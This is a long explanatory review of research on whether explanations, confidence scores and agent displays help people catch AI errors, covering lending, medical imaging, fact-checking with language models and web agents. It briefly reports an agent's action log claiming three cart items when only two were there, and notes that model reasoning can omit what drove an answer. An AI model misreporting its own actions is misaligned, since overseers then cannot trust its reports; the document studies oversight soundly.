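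Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked members of the public to rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios, including one about a retired woman who is refused a bank loan for home renovation. Some styles compared the person with people who had the same outcome, and others with people who had the opposite outcome or with the person's own past. Explanations that drew a contrast were not generally the most popular or the easiest to understand, and preferences varied with the situation and the reader. The study measured what people liked, which may differ from what helps an operator catch errors (the subject of the next section).

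A confidence score is usually a probability the model produces with its answer, sometimes adjusted to match past results. Scores are well calibrated if events scored at 35% happen about 35% of the time. Scores can be well calibrated on average but too high or too low for a particular group, and a model can give a very high score to its answer on a case unlike any in its training data.

The officer cannot tell from even a perfectly calibrated score whether this refusal is a mistake. If 35 of every 100 applicants like this one would default, the other 65 would repay, but the lender may still sensibly refuse all 100 because defaults cost so much. The officer can find a wrong input or a relevant fact that the model lacks, but cannot know whether this applicant would repay. A radiologist is in a better position, because whether the patient has a bleed is already settled at the time of the scan.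 Scores are more useful for deciding which cases to check. If a lender's model gives finer scores than this one, an applicant just below the cutoff deserves more of the officer's time than one far below it, because a small error could have changed the decision.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland who worked on the framework by Gaube and colleagues, has proposed that systems stop recommending an answer. In what he calls evaluative AI, the operator considers the possible decisions and the system gives evidence for and against each. This approach resembles the sepsis tool that Buijsman favours.

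One way to measure how strongly a fact counts as evidence is to compare how common it is among people with each outcome. Suppose missed payments are three times as common among borrowers who default as among those who repay, while ten years in the same job is half as common. The missed payments multiply the odds of default by 3 and the steady job by 0.5, so together they multiply the odds by 1.5. This is correct only if the two facts are independent within each group. If people with steady jobs also tend to miss fewer payments, multiplying counts some of the evidence twice.

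Miller's approach gives the officer evidence to weigh instead of an answer to accept or reject. It takes longer, and an officer who has already formed an impression may notice only the evidence that supports it. The approach is better suited to a disputed loan than to hundreds of routine applications a day.

### Models simple enough to read

Another option is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. The made-up lender's whole model could fit on a card:

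- start with 60 points
- subtract 10 for low income
- subtract 20 for a missed payment
- subtract another 10 if both apply.

The card is faithful because it is the model. It also shows the extra penalty for having both problems, which the Shapley values hide by splitting it between the two. An officer might well question that penalty, since people on low incomes are more likely to miss a payment.

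*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin thinks explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and can cause serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further and doubts that an opaque model is ever necessary for such a decision. It advises developers to aim for a readable model that is just as accurate, and criticises most of them for never trying.

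Lundberg and Lee say that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that on large modern datasets the most accurate models are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them. If they are right, a lender that insists on a readable model will refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who won't repay. However, the studies Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

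Whether a readable model can replace an opaque one probably depends on the data. Each entry on a loan application means something to a person, so a short list of rules can make good use of it. A single pixel in a head scan means almost nothing, so a readable model would first need to recognise anatomy, which usually requires a neural network. Rudin, however, includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace opaque ones. A provider can find out for its own product by building both kinds and comparing them on the same unseen cases.

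A simpler model can make equally good decisions. If the lender removes the last line of the card, the applicant with both problems scores 30 instead of 20, but the lender still refuses that applicant, and its decisions about the other three kinds of applicant stay the same. The simplification would change a decision only if the cutoff lay between 20 and 30.

But it does change the explanation. The Shapley values for the shorter card are −10 for income and −20 for the missed payment, instead of −15 and −25. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) found much larger differences across 24 datasets. It compared pairs of models that made the same yes-or-no predictions. In 35% of comparisons, the correlation between the two models' SHAP rankings of the factors was below 0.5. The rankings mostly agreed when the models were of the same type, but often disagreed when one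 model was based on decision trees and the other was linear.

Each of those explanations could still be faithful to its own model, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. A lender with a readable model can therefore truthfully tell an applicant why it refused them, while another lender whose model makes the same decisions could truthfully give a different reason.

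## Do explanations help people catch a system's errors?

Loan officers may still let wrong refusals stand when their lender gives them a faithful explanation of every score. To test whether explanations help, researchers need cases where they know the system is wrong, and a comparison group that sees the same advice without an explanation. They also need to report results separately for right and wrong advice, because an explanation that only makes people more inclined to agree will improve their decisions when the advice is right and worsen them when it is wrong.

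Some studies leave out wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* covered only cases in which the advice was correct, so its participants had no errors to catch. Other studies include errors but use a system that is far better at the task than people are. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done best by always agreeing with it. With a system that accurate, even a bad explanation raises people's scores if it persuades them to agree.

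### The results that shaped the debate

Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some workers worked without the AI. Others saw its answer with a confidence score, and most of these also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

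On beer reviews, workers averaged 82% accuracy alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, which was also better than the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they averaged 88%. In all three tasks, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy beyond what workers achieved with the AI's answer and confidence score, even when a person rather than software wrote or selected the explanations.

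These averages combine opposite effects. Explanations tended to raise workers' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by about 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes about books were easy to see, so workers learned to rely on it less. Few workers seem to have checked the explanations. In a sample of 409 comments about how they had used the AI, 29 workers mentioned using explanations to read faster and only 17 mentioned using them to test its reasoning.

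In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found a similar problem among clinicians. A systematically biased model led them to misdiagnose patients, and heat maps showing what the model had relied on did not prevent this.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary) above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers may want to pay less attention to both.

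That recommendation goes somewhat further than the evidence. The analysis combines results for right and wrong AI advice, so an explanation that helped with one and harmed the other could look useless. It also combines very different kinds of explanation, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to tell whether explanations work better with some types of AI than others.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task did matter. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people working alone judged 81% of bird photographs correctly, the AI judged 73% correctly, and together they reached 90%. When people used the same interface to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and only 69% with an AI that was again 73% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to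 trust advice about it. If so, an explanation may do little for someone who could not have judged the case without it.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues offer a reason for the disappointing results. They argue that people choose, not necessarily consciously, between accepting the AI's answer and making the effort to get the answer right, and that many explanations take about as much effort to check as the task takes to do.

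Suppose a participant earns 50 cents for a correct answer and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked takes no effort and earns 40 cents on average. Making sure of the answer earns the full 50 cents, so it is worthwhile only if the participant values the effort at less than 10 cents. In general, if the AI is right with probability *p*, a correct answer is worth *V* and the person values the effort of making sure at *c*, then making sure is worthwhile only when *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × *V*. An explanation can change what the person does only if it lowers *c* from above that limit to below it.

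Applied to an easy and a hard maze, with invented costs, this gives:

| Task and explanation | Cost of making sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, with or without an explanation | 3 cents | Make sure |
| Hard maze, no explanation | 30 cents | Accept the AI's answer |
| Hard maze, explanation that is slow to follow | 30 cents | Accept the AI's answer |
| Hard maze, explanation that is quick to follow | 8 cents | Make sure |

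The explanation matters only in the last row. The 8 cents include the effort of solving the maze from scratch when the AI turns out to be wrong. Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters' effort has the same logic, except that the effort needed to check is fixed.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it gave an explanation, it showed the route to that exit, which passed through a wall if the exit was wrong.

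People accepted fewer wrong answers on the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares) when the route was highlighted on the maze. Highlighting made no detectable difference on the two smaller sizes, although the researchers had expected an improvement on the medium one. When the AI gave the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong answers as often as with no explanation. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent, as the account predicts.

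One version coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw it, and it is a poor model of a real product, because software that could detect where its reasoning went wrong could correct the answer itself.

A more basic limitation is that a route through a maze lets anyone check the answer. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that methods such as SHAP do not necessarily show whether a prediction is true.

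The account can also explain earlier failures, perhaps a little too easily. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the review task in Bansal's study was too easy for explanations to save any effort, and that the arguments about logic questions were too hard to follow. After the fact, one could give either reason for almost any experiment in which explanations did not help. A firmer test would measure how long people take to do the task and to check the explanation, then use those times to predict the result before running the experiment.

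### Making people decide first

A designer can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, instead of making answers easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 online participants who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to request it.

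The published results give the share of people who picked the right ingredient across all questions and on those the AI got wrong. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the share for the rest follows approximately:

| Support | AI right (calculated) | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
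| Decide first, wait or ask | 67% | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately did far worse than people with no AI at all. The delays recovered less than half of that loss. They also seem to have made people slightly less willing to accept good suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A hospital might still prefer the delays if wrong suggestions were dangerous and rejecting a right one meant only that someone had to look again.

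Buçinca and colleagues combined the three kinds of delay in this comparison and found no significant differences between them, so the result is not specific to deciding first. Every suggestion participants saw came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped or harmed.

The delays reduced user satisfaction somewhat, though less than people often suppose. Participants rated the systems with delays as significantly more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted them a little less and were a little less keen to use them often, but those differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is a more worrying finding for companies that choose designs by user ratings.

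Later studies show that people can still rely too much on AI even when they give their own answer first. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. In 203 cases, the participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Participants switched to a wrong answer in 94 of those cases (46%).

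In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in which 283 online participants predicted whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the 73% they would have scored by always copying the AI.

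Spillner and colleagues also tested whether people were paying attention by hiding an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one of the explanations. Of those who had the test, 87% missed it. Those who answered quickly were as accurate as those who took longer, so these participants had not simply stopped trying. The AI had agreed with everybody's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole experiment, people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them as when it disagreed.

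Explanations are of limited help even in a system that makes people decide first. If a loan officer and the model make the same mistake, the officer will probably not read the explanation closely enough to find it. Deciding first can also make people stubborn, since participants who took longer over their first answer were less likely to change it.

In a study by Spillner and colleagues, wordier explanations persuaded people more. The researchers presented the same information about which factors mattered as highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. People who saw the paragraph and said they had no experience with AI switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The researchers made these comparisons after their original plan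 for the study had failed, so the results are better treated as ideas to test in future experiments than as firm findings.

### The tutoring experiment

An experiment that separated the persuasive effect of text from that of the AI's answer shows it more clearly. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise had to be specific and credit the student's effort, so "good job" would fail. GPT-4 labelled each piece of praise as effective or not, and the researchers chose examples so that 80% of its labels were right. Everyone judged some examples without AI, some with only the label, and some with a written explanation, highlighted words or both.

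| Participants and support | Mistakes when AI was wrong | Mistakes when AI was right | Overall accuracy | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 52% | 25% | 69.6% | 6.7 |
| Tutors, label | 66% | 21% | 70.3% | 5.9 |
| Tutors, label and text | 75% | 16% | 72.6% | 10.3 |
| Others, no AI | 54% | 22% | 71.4% | 7.2 |
| Others, label | 76% | 13% | 74.2% | 6.9 |
| Others, label and text | 80% | 12% | 74.8% | 11.9 |

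Across both groups, written explanations significantly reduced under-reliance and significantly increased over-reliance. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, and both made people much slower. No group did as well as the AI would have alone.

People with no AI got about half of the same examples wrong, because these were hard cases for them too, so the AI did not cause every mistake in the first column of figures. For tutors, the label added 14 percentage points to the error rate and the text added another nine, bringing it to 75%. Reporting only the 75% would greatly exaggerate how much the AI misled them.

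The same explanation can look helpful in one product and harmful in another, depending on how often the AI is right. Text explanations reduced the tutors' mistakes by five percentage points when the AI was right and increased them by nine when it was wrong. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 examples, the text prevents 4 mistakes and adds 1.8, a net reduction of 2.2. If the AI were right on only 60, the text would prevent 3 mistakes and add 3.6, a net increase of 0.6. The two effects balance when the AI is right about 64% of the time, assuming people would respond in the same way to a less accurate system.

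A provider could therefore truthfully report that explanations improved its users' decisions even though they made users worse at catching errors.

### Other recent evidence

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications with no AI, with AI advice alone or with one of four styles of explanation. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy compared with some other kinds, although participants found them harder to understand. Showing how much each feature contributed did not improve accuracy compared with the other kinds of support. The benefit of counterfactuals came mainly when the AI was right, because people then followed it more and found the task less demanding. This is useful to a lender, but it is weak evidence that counterfactuals help people catch the AI's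 mistakes.

The most favourable evidence on error detection is fairly modest. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, explanations led people to accept more correct advice without significantly reducing their resistance to wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance, but they used an explanation that could prove an answer wrong.

For generative AI, the follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, is more encouraging than their first analysis in 2024. It uses AI agents to find and analyse new experiments, and by October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people working alone.

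It would be a mistake to conclude that explanations have started to work as a safeguard. The comparison with people working alone is the one that Bansal and colleagues criticised, because an explanation can improve it simply by persuading people to follow a good system. Vaccaro and colleagues did not separate right from wrong advice, and they warn that experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. (The next section looks at experiments on language models directly, including whether sources help people check facts.)

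### What makes an explanation useful for catching errors

The experiments are most consistent with the idea that an explanation is useful when it directs people to something they can check for themselves. A highlighted route in a hard maze was easy to check because people could see if it went through a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review did not save much work because the review was short enough to read in full. A paragraph of reasoning about a tutor's praise gave people an argument to agree with, but no independent fact to test it against.

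In the lender's case, the officer can look up the record if the explanation names the missed payment, but has nothing specific to check if the explanation is only that the applicant resembles people who default.

The same reasoning suggests that heat maps will help radiologists more with false alarms than with missed bleeds. If the tool marks a region as a bleed, the radiologist can look there and may recognise a harmless calcification. If the tool reports no bleed, it may mark no region to inspect, and the radiologist has to read the whole scan as before. A hospital that mainly fears missed bleeds would therefore get little help from heat maps in catching them.

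The operator must also know enough to recognise the error, and have enough time and reason to look for it. A 50-cent bonus was enough to change how people handled mazes. In an office, a target of 60 applications an hour could have the opposite effect, because each minute spent checking makes the target harder to meet. Slowing people down before they see the advice can help when accepting it quickly would be dangerous, but if a manager adds a delay without reducing the workload, people may spend it on something else.

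### Do the findings apply to professionals?

Most participants in these experiments were paid a few dollars for less than half an hour's work on an unfamiliar task. Professionals know more, and their mistakes have consequences for other people and for their own careers. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, higher stakes should make professionals check more carefully. But professionals also face queues and interruptions, and have already handled hundreds of similar cases. A short online study reproduces none of these conditions.

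The tutoring experiment is one of the few to give professionals and members of the public the same task. Tutors were less likely than the public to follow wrong labels, but more likely to reject right ones. Because right labels were four times as common, the tutors were slightly less accurate overall. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the tutors' scepticism or confidence in their own expertise. Text had a persuasive effect on tutors as well as the public. However, the tutors' average age was only 22, and people with decades of experience might respond differently.

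In medicine, the results are broadly similar where comparable studies exist. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also had a heat map, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The review rates only eight of the studies it assessed (about 16%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

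Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite a simulated diagnosis study in which correct advice greatly helped 223 health professionals, while incorrect advice pushed their accuracy below what they achieved unaided. They also conclude from other research that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. So there is little reason to assume that professional training makes people immune to a wrong but well-presented answer. (How radiologists' experience affects this comes up in a later section.)

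The size of the effects is much harder to generalize than their direction. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in their large 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants. Estimates from crowd workers may therefore understate how much professionals gain from good advice, but they don't show whether professionals would be better at rejecting bad advice.

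AI systems in laboratory studies also make mistakes unusually often. The AI was wrong in about one case in six on the reviews in Bansal's study, one in five in the maze and tutoring experiments, and one in four in the study of meals. Such frequent errors remind people to look closely. A radiologist whose tool is wrong once in 50 scans gets far fewer reminders, so automation complacency is probably a bigger problem in practice than these experiments suggest.

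## How can operators check language models and agents?

In most experiments on explanations, the system picks one of a few possible answers. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text instead, and a single page can contain dozens of claims. Suppose the made-up lender uses one to summarize each applicant's documents for the loan officer. The summary may state the applicant's income correctly, get a missed payment wrong and omit a second job. The officer can't simply accept or override the whole page, and nothing on it shows what the model left out.

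A language model also usually generates its own explanations, whereas feature attributions and heat maps come from a separate calculation on the model. If the officer asks why the model recommended a refusal, it generates an answer the same way it generated the recommendation.

An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as browsing websites, running code or changing files. It may take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work. If the lender's agent opens the wrong customer's credit record early on, its recommendation will be wrong even if every later step is sensible.

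It is also hard to guess where these systems will fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "jagged frontier", AI's tendency to fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks they find hard. Even when a model has produced an excellent analysis of company accounts, an officer cannot assume that it added up three payslips correctly.

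Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. Judging by the tool's record alone, the chance was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, so bids fell by much less than the tool's apparent value. (Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, which may explain why even the highest bids were low.)

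### What is evidence and what is more output?

An operator may see several kinds of material alongside a model's answer. How much each is worth as evidence depends mainly on where it came from:

| What the operator sees | Where it comes from | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The model | Claims to check |
| Visible reasoning | The model | A warning if it reveals a problem, but little reassurance if it doesn't |
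| Cited source | The model or a search tool picks the link; someone else usually wrote the page | Evidence once the operator has opened the page and found the claim there |
| Contradiction within or between answers | A comparison of the model's outputs | Proof that at least one statement is wrong, but not which one |
| Plan | The model | A statement of what the agent should do, not of what it did |
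| Action log in the agent's own words | The model | Claims about what happened |
| Screenshot, bank record or saved file | Other software | Evidence of what happened, as far as it goes |

Action logs are easy to misjudge because they look like the automatic records that ordinary software keeps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had an agent order a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

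Contradictions are useful because the operator can sometimes find them without outside information. Consistency is much weaker evidence, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested several of these materials on 308 online participants. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Some replies gave only the answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both.

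| Theta's reply | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, as in many earlier experiments on other kinds of AI. Sources without an explanation helped people both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Adding an explanation removed most of the benefit of sources on wrong answers.

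The figures in the last column are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The main experiment had no group working without AI, so it shows how the replies compare with each other but doesn't measure how far Theta misled people.

As in the tutoring experiment, overall accuracy can hide the harm that explanations do when the model is wrong. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74 of 100 questions correctly with an explanation and sources, and 69 with sources alone. But with the explanation, they would accept 7.7 of the model's ten wrong answers, compared with 6.8 with sources alone.

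Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but when Theta was wrong, people who opened one still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

Kim and colleagues cite research showing that AI search tools frequently make statements their sources do not support, and that chatbots sometimes invent sources. Several participants in their own experiment found answers more credible simply because they came with links, so a link can make a wrong answer more persuasive if nobody opens it.

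Three of the experiment's 12 explanations for wrong answers accidentally contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In one, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants answered correctly 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer and 17% when it did not, but those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

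This is a modest success, because 70% of people still gave the wrong answer when the reply contained the information to refute it. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. In the lender's summaries, ordinary software could catch some contradictions by recalculating every total and comparing each figure with the application form.

### Evidence without a verdict

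If people rarely open links, a designer can show them the relevant passage directly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence score.

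Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people working without it were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers gave separate groups of about 72 people different parts of its output to find out which parts helped on these difficult sentences.

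Search results and quotations worked best. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw only these were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing people two opposing arguments made no significant difference either way, perhaps because they ignored both.

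The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so people could check the claim against text the model had not written. But the model chose which passages to show, and a set of accurate quotations can be one-sided. The study also does not show that people can resist bad evidence, because Jain and colleagues sorted cases by whether the final verdict was right. They point out that the search results behind a wrong verdict may still have been sound.

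The benefit disappeared as people gained practice. In a later round, people from the same pool judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly without help. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. An organisation that tests a display on new staff should therefore test it again once they have some experience.

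### Can a model's confidence show which answers to check?

Jain and colleagues also used the confidence score to decide which sentences needed human review. They accepted the fact-checker's verdict when more than 62% of its runs agreed, and otherwise took the majority view of several people who had seen the quotations. This raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 91.3%.

The score was informative but imperfect. According to the published figures, the fact-checker was right on about 92% of the sentences it was confident about, but there were so many of these that they contained about 125 of its 236 errors. An organisation that had people review only the uncertain sentences would leave more than half of the errors unexamined, however good its reviewers were.

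A broader study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that is no longer current, and 1,886 questions about general and expert knowledge, long documents and deception. On questions where the model's confidence was lowest, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

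People's accuracy on 122 of these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the 37.7% the model achieved alone. It improved by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which is a little strong because the suggestions did not make people less accurate when the model was wrong. But they gave no clear help in those cases, where an overseer was most needed. With so few questions, a moderate benefit is still possible. The participants were also members of the public, who might be less able than experts to recognise a mistake.

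Participants tended to focus on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. An interface that offers alternatives may therefore encourage independent thought less than its designers hope. Shuffling the suggestions would at least stop the model's top-ranked one from always appearing first.

Xu and colleagues also tried having the model break each question into smaller parts and send people the parts it was unsure about. This failed on questions about deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might have been deceiving someone about gardening, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. On these questions, the model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A loan officer who answers only the questions a model sends could miss a problem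 in the same way.

### Checking an agent's work

With agents, the operator also has to find the step that went wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI shows a plan, a written log of its actions, screenshots and a final summary.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. Participants found the logs long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

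The second study tested three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People correctly assessed 39% of wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist, though the comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can visit the right website and look up the right prices, then copy down the wrong number.

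For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log and added links from each item to the relevant text, screenshot and website. They compared it with the ordinary display:

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong results that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
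| Average confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row is calculated from the averages and percentages the researchers published. It shows that participants made slightly more correct judgements with the new display because they rejected no correct results, whereas they rejected two with the ordinary display. The rise did not come from catching more errors.

With only twelve participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the increase in confidence is only just distinguishable from chance. But the increase is plausible because the researchers based the checklist on the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick beside it, which made the agent's own claim more convincing.

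Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday work. If so, the test probably overstates how many errors people would catch at work, whichever display they had.

The list of assumptions still seems useful because it shows choices that are easy to miss in a log. In the first study, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents can get a different price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. At the lender, the officer would learn more from "treated the March bonus as regular income" than from a list of the files the agent had opened. However, the model also generates the list of assumptions, and it cannot reliably include one it has not identified.

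Operators can also intervene before an agent finishes. Magentic-UI lets people edit the agent's plan and requires their approval before an action that cannot be undone, such as a payment. An officer approving a payment can check the amount and account number against the loan agreement, which is much less work than reconstructing an hour of browsing. Approval does not help with a mistake that looks harmless at the time, such as opening the wrong customer's file.

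### Is visible reasoning a faithful record?

Many models write out their working before they answer, and some products show it to the user. This text, often called a chain of thought, is more likely to be faithful than reasons the model writes afterwards, because the model uses the working as input when it generates the answer. But the working can omit other things that influenced the answer.

People who know less about language models tend to trust the models' accounts of how they reached their answers more. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them about its replies. Nine thought the replies gave a somewhat faithful account of how the system had reached its answers, often because the replies set out steps or cited sources. Three, all of whom knew the technology well, firmly disagreed. One argued that developers had trained ChatGPT to produce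 answers that look like explanations because people find those most useful.

The evidence favours those who doubt language models' explanations. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which the explanations did not match the process behind the models' answers, and others in which people could manipulate models into justifying false information. They argue that nobody can reliably tell whether an explanation is faithful without access to the model's internals. An outsider can still expose some failures by experiment. If changing a loan applicant's name changes the model's recommendation, but its reasoning mentions only income both times, the reasoning has left out something that mattered. Passing such a test does not prove that the reasoning is complete, because the investigator may have changed the wrong detail.

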